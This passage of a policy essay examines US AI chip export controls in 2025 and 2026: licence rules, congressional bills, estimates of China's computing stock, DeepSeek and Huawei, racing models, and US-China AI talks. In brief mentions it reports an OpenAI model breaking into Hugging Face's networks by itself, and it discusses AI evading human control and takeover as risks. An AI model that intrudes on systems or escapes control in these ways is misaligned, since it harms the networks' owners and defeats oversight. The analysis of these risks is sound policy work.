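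Sellers also need a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Sales to companies based in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while its Malaysian competitors need one. The exemption makes sense if American companies are less likely to pass chips to China, but it also gives the largest cloud companies another advantage over local ones.

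The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in China and other restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. It formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on closed model weights.

The reasons for the new rule were almost entirely about misuse by states. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, and support cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. The text follows an executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", but none of its examples of danger involve a system escaping human control.

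The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have been in charge of its own rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that White House officials were discussing whether to force out Lutnick, whose department includes BIS. The rule may change again, since the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

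### Congress and the defence bill

Congress was meanwhile trying to make the controls harder to reverse. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Attaching a measure to the defence bill gives it a better chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The Chinese government objected to the AI Overwatch Act and two other measures, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

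The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The president could therefore no longer allow Blackwell sales to China by announcing them, as Trump did with the H200. The bill also addresses Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, as does a separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act.

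The Chip Security Act aims to curb smuggling by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people smuggle computers containing its chips into China. That week Nvidia announced that companies renting out its chips outside the United States would have to install software that can track the chips for government audits. Tracking would show where a chip was but not how it was being used. It would also give Beijing, which has already accused Nvidia of building in ways to track its chips, a stronger reason to distrust American chips.

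The MATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, after giving US allies 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced a proposed ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement that companies get US permission.

In 2025 Nvidia lobbied with White House support against an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, and helped keep it out of the defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China, an idea that reappeared a few weeks later in the conditions for H200 licences. At the December hearing, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million lobbying against his legislation before coming to support it.

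Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip bills for the first time. Faisal wrote that this was the last approval needed to attach all three to the defense bill, and that congressional leaders expected to release the combined text within days. Congress had not passed it as of 4 December.

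### Which worries the controls were meant to address

Officials mostly justified tighter controls by pointing to military use or misuse, and looser ones by pointing to trade or American leadership. But two administrations could share the goal of American leadership and still adopt opposite policies, which helps explain why the rules on the H20 and H200 went back and forth. Sullivan wanted to preserve that lead by denying China chips, while Lutnick wanted to do so by making Chinese developers rely on American ones.

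Misalignment had little influence on the chip rules, even after the government had recognised it as a danger. Biden's 2023 order listed evasion of human control among the threats from powerful models, but BIS did not make it a main reason for any of the rules. The H200 licence conditions, for example, cover who may use the chips, for what purposes, and who may receive the resulting weights, but they do not require anyone to test whether a model trained on the chips stays under its developer's control.

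## Did the chip controls slow China's AI?

The chip controls almost certainly left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. They probably delayed its best models too, though nobody has measured by how much, and on many tests those models are only months behind. The controls also sent some of Nvidia's customers to Huawei and led some Chinese developers to design models around scarce hardware. China can be short of chips, publish good models and build up its own chip industry at the same time, so neither a good Chinese model nor a chip shortage is enough to show whether the controls worked, though commentators often treat one or the other as proof.

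### China's computing power

Researchers usually measure a country's stock of AI chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's stock at 2.8 million by adding up the chips the country had obtained by every route. A separate estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models need, was nearly the same.

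| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

China's total, including rented chips, is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, its share is about 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar estimate, based on customs records: about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. In a speech that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, a Chinese official gave a national total of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it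 equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside the country.

Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A fifth of that would be 4.6 million, more than China's whole stock that spring. The comparison is rough because a customer's share of revenue can differ from its share of the computing power sold. Beijing has also caused some of the 2026 shortfall by discouraging companies from buying the H200s that Washington now allows.

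The first controls, in October 2022, did little. China legally bought about 63,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia and AMD in the two years before them, and about 155,000, as A800s and H800s, in the year after. Chinese buyers had to settle for the H20 only after October 2023. They bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as just 224,000 H100-equivalents, though that figure understates how well the H20 runs trained models.

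### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is hard to measure because most of the evidence concerns people who attracted attention. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates. For the first, Epoch added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It assumed that these were about a quarter of all smuggled chips, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

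Two cases make up most of the known smuggling, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed. Both were still allegations when Epoch wrote. Epoch's estimate depends even more on the assumed detection rate. Epoch considered rates from 10% to 80% plausible, and the lowest implies eight times as much smuggling as the highest. Trade records give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

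Even small leaks matter, because the controls' official aim is to keep chips from China's armed forces. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. So few chips would not train a leading model, but they could support weapons research.

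Rented computing is the least certain part of the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say. ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese developers could use distant chips for large training runs, but the White House suspects that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, which suggests they can.

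### Complaints of shortage

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that computing power was the main gap between Chinese and American developers. According to a leaked transcript, summarised in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Liang estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind the Americans, with a twentieth of their computing power. He also thought that a shortage of chips for experiments explained much of the apparent gap in talent.

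虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) warns that software produced the transcript, that the numbers may contain errors and that DeepSeek has not confirmed them. But institutional investors in DeepSeek had vouched for the transcript, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). Liang was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to blame a problem that money might solve. Still, DeepSeek had made the same complaint in a technical paper the previous December. Huawei also admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet Chinese demand for AI chips and was limiting exports (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь*, 2026).

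### DeepSeek's R1 as a test case

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a rival to OpenAI's best reasoning model, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had reported training the base model on only 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months, at a rental cost of $5.6 million. If so few chips were enough, stopping China from buying more seemed pointless. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day.

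Defenders of the controls pointed out that the 2,048 chips were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. They were less than 2% of the roughly 116,000 H800s that Chinese companies had bought by then. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, staff or chip purchases.

Both sides had a point, but about different rules. R1 is good evidence that the October 2022 rule failed, because the rule let DeepSeek buy the H800 chips it needed. R1 is very weak evidence about the stricter rule of October 2023, since chips stay useful for years after a company buys them. If that rule worked, its effects would appear later, as the H800s aged and leading models needed more computing power.

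### What later models add

DeepSeek's difficulty training a successor to R1 is the closest thing to direct evidence that the controls caused a delay. According to Epoch, the company tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It released a preview of V4 in April 2026, fifteen months after R1. Other problems may have contributed to the wait, but DeepSeek would have had less reason to try Huawei's chips if it had had plenty of Nvidia's.

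V4 runs on Huawei's chips, though it is unclear how much of its training was done on them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the 16,000 Huawei chips Liang mentioned could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Those stages mostly involve running the model rather than changing its weights. No public evidence shows that Huawei's chips were used for the first and most demanding stage.

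Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that this took about 10^25 operations, three times as many as DeepSeek's base model took, and judges the account technically feasible. So China can train a large model without Nvidia. But LongCat performs about as well as Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI had probably used about that much computation to train GPT-4 by early 2023.

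Kimi K3 is a much stronger model but poorer evidence about the controls. If the White House is right, Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips abroad and copied from Claude, so it doesn't show what a Chinese developer can do without getting around the controls. Cunningham estimates that a training run on K3's scale would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, but could in theory take five on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The final run may also account for only a fifth of the computing that goes into a model. Developers who are short of chips may therefore still be able to build a model, but they have fewer chances to try ideas and recover from mistakes.

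The effect of the controls is harder to measure in months. Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones despite a much larger gap in computing power. Followers can learn from published methods and the leader's outputs, and they can skip the leader's failed experiments. Liang's figure of 12 to 18 months is also longer than the gap on most tests, perhaps because tests miss some of what the best models can do. The controls probably caused part of the delay, but the available evidence does not show how much.

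### Huawei's progress and its limits

Huawei expected $12 billion of revenue from its AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, 2026). Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that its Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Chinese companies bought Huawei's chips in large part because they had lost access to Nvidia's better ones.

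Huawei still makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also less powerful, so its 2026 output would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's at running finished models than at training them. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, in a test that reports at the time described as running a finished model. On paper, the 910C has about 80% of the H100's processing power, and software probably explains some of the shortfall. For training, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten 910Cs.

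Much of this production relied on foreign components. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. The 910C also used South Korean high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of that year's chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while another 750,000 will use a slower kind.

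Huawei's Ascend 950 shows how making chips in China limits the company. It succeeds the 910C but is weaker by the official measure of processing performance. Huawei used smaller dies, probably because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces fewer defective ones at that size. Huawei plans to sell a stronger chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, but Epoch expects the company to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

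### Do the controls help China's chipmakers?

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls are working. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that banning American chips speeds up China's progress by giving its chipmakers a market without foreign competitors. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* adds that developers who have rewritten their programs for Huawei's chips may not want to switch back.

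Huawei's sales fit ITIF's argument, and so does Epoch's account of how Chinese developers who move work to Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix for all users. But ITIF has trouble explaining the shortage. It claims China has a quarter of the world's computing capacity and more than it needs, which conflicts with the other estimates and with what DeepSeek and Huawei have said. ITIF's figure seems to cover data centres in general, including those full of ordinary servers, which are of little use for training a leading model.

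Beijing's behaviour is also a problem for ITIF's argument. In September 2025, after Washington had allowed H20 sales again, China told its companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. ITIF takes this as a sign that the American ban had been giving China what it wanted. But if Beijing will protect Huawei whatever Washington allows, as its resistance to the H200 suggests, selling more American chips cannot win back the market. China's drive for self-sufficiency also began before the AI chip controls. The United States cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and by 2023 the company was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, as Brookings' *Ball game's over* recounts.

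The Council on Foreign Relations also misread Beijing when it called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, since China discouraged purchases of the better chips as well. The Council named computing power as the one foundation of America's lead in AI. If it were, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as the gap in computing power grew, but they have not clearly done so. The Council's forecasts leave out smuggled and rented chips, which make up about half of ChinaTalk's total.

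The Council's forecast of Huawei's output has been more accurate. Its central estimate of 400,000 chips in 2025 was probably far too low, since Epoch's later estimate matches the 800,000 that the Council called a "very aggressive" assumption. But even on that assumption, the Council expected Huawei to produce only about 4 or 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, which is close to Epoch's current estimate.

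The two organisations agree on the value of controls on chipmaking equipment. In an earlier paper, ITIF (2025) called them "a far more effective way to slow China's AI" than broad chip bans, and the Council credits them with holding back Chinese factories. Together, the two accounts explain the facts better than either does alone: the ban on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers, while the controls on equipment and memory kept it from supplying them all. If so, selling China more Nvidia chips would increase its computing power immediately, with only a chance of slowing Huawei's growth later.

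### Efficiency under pressure

The best evidence that the controls changed how Chinese developers work comes from designs that compensate for a particular restriction. DeepSeek wrote its own low-level code to keep its H800s calculating while data moved over their slowed connections. Meituan's main problem was that its chips had little memory, so it divided LongCat's training among them in six ways and reduced how much of a text the model has to process at each step.

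Other savings are harder to credit to the controls. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. But American researchers developed this kind of model before the controls existed, and every developer wants to spend less on computing. Better methods also don't make up for a shortage of chips, because a rival with more chips can use the same methods, and Chinese developers make that easy by publishing many of theirs.

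### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed without the controls. Chip sales from before the controls are a poor guide to what China would have bought, because ChatGPT's release transformed demand within two months of the first rule. Chinese companies also bought chips and memory early because they expected tighter limits, so the controls raised some purchases before they reduced others. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, so without the controls, more for China might have meant fewer for American companies.

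Better measurements could still narrow the dispute. Cloud companies could report how much computing power they rent to customers based in China, which is the largest unknown in the estimates. Inspecting a random sample of exported chips would show how many had gone missing and replace Epoch's guess about how much smuggling investigators detect. Researchers could also take apart Ascend 950s to see who made the processors and memory, and test large groups of them on training rather than relying on Huawei's specifications.

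To measure how much the controls delayed Chinese developers, researchers would need records of training runs, including failed ones, showing which chips a developer used and for how long. If Chinese developers needed as much computing power as American ones to reach the same ability, and spent the extra months waiting for that computing power, the chip shortage would explain why they were behind. If they needed far less, better methods or copying probably made up for some of the missing chips.

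Huawei's output after the memory stockpile runs out will be another test of the controls. Epoch expects that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. A fall towards that level in 2027 would be strong evidence that the memory controls are holding Huawei back. If its output keeps growing without large-scale smuggling, China's chipmakers will have advanced faster than the Council and Epoch expected.

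## Do chip controls buy time for safety or speed up the race?

Chip controls could buy time for safety or speed up the race. They buy time if they add more to the American lead than China regains by hurrying, and if American developers use some of that lead to work on safety. By December 2026 there was little sign that developers had done so. The United States and China had still held talks on AI despite the controls, but the talks had produced no limits on what each side may build.

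Advocates of chip controls mostly fear misuse of the strongest AI by an authoritarian state, while critics mostly fear the haste that comes from rivalry. Some critics also think an AI system beyond human control would be just as dangerous if Americans had built it.

### The case for controls

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known advocate of chip controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 just after DeepSeek released R1, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to make. If China could get that many, he argued, it and the United States would both have such AI, creating a "bipolar world". China could then put more of its talent and money into military uses, and might take a commanding lead. If it could not get the chips, only the United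 States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep the chips from China.

This is an argument about misuse by a state. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. The argument is strongest for uses that need large numbers of chips. Amodei concedes that the controls were never meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, which is enough for a good deal of military research.

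Amodei argued that a longer lead could make AI safer in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after his January essay, which does not make that claim. If the United States and China are level, he said, neither can risk slowing down, and anyone who proposes an American safety law will be told, correctly in his view, that China would jump ahead. But a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. It can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Amodei was not confident about this and said it might prove futile. In May 2026 Anthropic proposed aiming for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

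Amodei also argued that a few Western developers are easier to govern than developers in rival states. One law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and each company then knows that the others must take the same precautions. No authority could bind developers in both the United States and China in this way. The argument depends on somebody passing such a law, and Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or anything like it.

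Finally, Washington might be able to use chips in negotiations. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lagged only in the last. David Feith, another advocate of controls, adds that scale is increasingly an advantage in frontier AI. Washington could in principle offer China more chips in return for inspections of China's largest training runs, and stop deliveries if China broke the agreement. Anthropic argues more broadly that democracies will get better terms, and more useful talks on safety, if they negotiate from a large lead.

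### The case against

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concentrates on catastrophic risks, rejects the premise that a country does best by racing whatever its rival does. It argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race, that people may overestimate what the winner gains, and that haste sacrifices some safety. The paper opposes racing in general, and someone could accept all of its arguments and still support chip controls, because the controls slow the rival down without speeding up the leader.

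But many advocates want to do both. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for strong export controls and "proactive development efforts". Chinese officials have little reason to believe the controls are meant to buy time for safety when the same advocates present them as part of a plan to win.

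China's reaction to new controls gives the critics some support. In November 2026 its foreign ministry called the latest rule "economic coercion" that went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Asia Times (2026) found a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had warned that the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow.

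Amodei replied that both countries will race as fast as they can by default. If he is right, the controls cannot provoke much extra effort. They also limit what extra effort can achieve, because developers ordered to hurry would still be short of chips. The critics' argument is stronger if there is enough time for China to build its own chip industry. Amodei thought that would take 10 to 15 years, which is far too long to matter if the decisive period ends by 2030.

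People who put misalignment first have a different objection. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one. If they might not, how carefully the leader proceeds matters more than who is ahead, and a lead is worth having only if the leader uses it to take more care.

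In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that the controls would keep the strongest models in American hands, because he thought China and several other countries could steal the first ones almost immediately. Someone pointed out in reply that a thief would still need chips to run a stolen model on a large scale. So the controls might limit how much China could use a stolen model, but the United States would still lose its lead in ability.

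The controls also concentrate power, which is partly their purpose in Amodei's essay. He hoped that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build smarter AI systems. He wanted to deny China military dominance, not medicine or prosperity, but the export rules don't oblige the United States to share either. CNAS (2025) observed that other nations had learned from Biden's abandoned caps on chip sales that the United States was willing and able to control their access to computing power. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to trusting Amodei with so much power when his own company is winning the race. Karpf fears that the small group of developers Amodei considers easy to govern will govern itself.

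### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the worry about racing. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed *capability* and chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

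A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, which ranges from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety has a simple formula, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

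Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of a result worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its safety enough to overtake it.

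The formula can represent both sides of the dispute over chip controls, which could widen the leader's lead but also increase enmity. Doubling the lead to 0.6 would let the leader be completely safe. But if the controls also doubled enmity to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.6 and the risk of disaster at 40%.

What the teams know also matters. The table applies the model's formulas to capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as skipping precautions.

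| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows the race is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide it, while a team that doesn't know its position has less to gain from the same cut. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later qualified this result in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*. They modelled states racing to use a dangerous military technology, and found less risk when capabilities were public than when each state knew only its own. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. For chip controls, this makes a small,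 well-measured lead the worst kind, and outside testers now publish the gap between American and Chinese models every few weeks.

Several of the model's assumptions do not fit this race, most importantly its assumption about the second team. The leader's safety depends on its lead over that team, and Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, another American company. Chip controls on China do not affect that lead. They can make the leader more careful only if something else, such as a law, stops American developers from racing one another.

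The model also assumes a single winner, whose AI is the only one that can cause a disaster. In reality, companies release new AI systems every few months, and a badly tested one from the country in second place could also do great harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. That fits an AI takeover but not a cyberattack on one country's hospitals.

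The model also holds capability fixed, but a real rival can speed up, copy or steal. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the weaker of two states catch up or overtake the other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh go further by letting two firms decide at every moment whether to continue. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does.

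In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms both stop racing by a definite point if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. They may race until disaster strikes if the news arrives too slowly or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. If it does, the length of the lead matters less than whether each country can see, and believe, that the other has stopped. Chip controls would help if tracking the chips made large training runs easier to detect, but would do harm if they destroyed what trust there was. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can also tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first.

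### A lead of 6 months or 12

A simple example with invented numbers shows how large China's response would have to be to cancel the benefit of the controls. An American developer will finish a powerful model in month 12. Its Chinese rival would finish a similar one in month 18 without controls, or in month 24 with them. The American developer would like to spend 4 extra months on safety, but will do so only if it expects to be at least 3 months ahead afterwards.

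| Case | Rival finishes | Lead before the delay | Lead after a 4-month delay | Does the leader delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | Month 18 | 6 months | 2 months | No |
| Controls, no response | Month 24 | 12 months | 8 months | Yes |
| Controls, rival saves 3 months | Month 21 | 9 months | 5 months | Yes |
| Controls, rival saves 5 months | Month 19 | 7 months | 3 months | Yes, just |
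| Controls, rival saves 6 months | Month 18 | 6 months | 2 months | No |
| Controls, rival saves 8 months | Month 16 | 4 months | 0 months | No |

The extra lead disappears if the rival saves 6 months by working a third faster, doing 24 months' work in 18. The extra safety disappears once the rival saves more than 5 months, because the leader then no longer thinks it has time for the delay. If the rival saves more than 6 months, the controls leave the leader worse off than if it had done nothing.

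Even a smaller response does harm that the table leaves out. If the rival saves 3 months by skipping its own tests, the American model is safer, but the Chinese model that arrives in month 21 is more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues would not count this harm, because only the winner's precautions matter in their model of the race.

If a second American company were due to finish in month 13, a 4-month delay would put the first company 3 months behind it, whether the American lead over China was 6 months or 12. The controls would then lengthen the national lead without giving any single company a reason to wait.

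### How American developers used their lead

Events in 2026 look more like the case with a second American company. At the World Economic Forum that January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed this would be better for the world. Neither company paused. Amodei explained that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to get.

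American developers sometimes delayed a release. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could fix their software first. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Here the American lead gave defenders time to prepare against misuse, since the delay would have achieved little if a Chinese company had already published an equally capable model. But while Anthropic held back the finished model, it kept building the next one. By June it was selling Claude Fable 5 to the general public.

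In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. In his January 2025 essay, he had written that this process might turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one. By September 2026, he thought developers should pursue it very carefully, "if at all", and wanted them to slow down. A developer cannot make the most of this process and hold it back at the same time, so the two benefits Amodei expected from a lead, lasting advantage and time for safety, compete with each other.

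In partial defence, he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. On that view, using the lead to slow down has only recently become worthwhile. The lead was also far shorter than the two years he had imagined. Chinese models were only months behind on most tests, so nobody has seen what American developers would do with a long lead.

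Political pressure could still stop them from using the lead for safety. If officials treat the lead itself as the goal, they will never consider it long enough to give some of it up. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Elliot Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) sided with President Trump, who had been posting about the importance of winning.

### The US-China talks of 2026

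Trump and Xi first discussed AI in Beijing in May. The two sides signed nothing on it, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Reports emerged in July of a meeting planned for September. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration.

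Xi then visited Washington for three days in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on communication in a military crisis. The visit produced no major breakthroughs, but the channel could matter if one country's AI system broke into another's networks by itself, as OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. The first country's government could then explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

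Events in November were stronger evidence that new chip controls do not make talks impossible. On the 16th, just as Trump set out for Asia, the Commerce Department issued its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Beijing protested and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and they met on the 19th. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that, by China's account, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

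That counts against the strongest form of the critics' claim, that controls shut off cooperation, but it does not show that the controls helped. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology, and neither government announced limits on training or a way to check on the other. Promises to talk and to keep humans involved demand little of either government, so they can survive a good deal of hostility, while an agreement to slow down would need much more trust.

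The evidence on bargaining power is mixed as well. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to forestall new export controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network in November that China needed to stop the "spiral" of additional controls. Beijing's wish to change the controls gives Washington something to bargain with. But when the United States allowed sales of the H200, it asked for a share of the money rather than anything on safety, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip anyway. The November protest suggests that access to rented chips abroad would be worth more in a negotiation.

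Any such bargain would also require Chinese leaders to believe that the US government could keep its side. Garcia Herrero said Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions within the Trump administration. If they are right, one group of American officials could promise chips in exchange for inspections, and another could stop the deliveries a few months later. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

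## Why did the rule to identify cloud customers stall?

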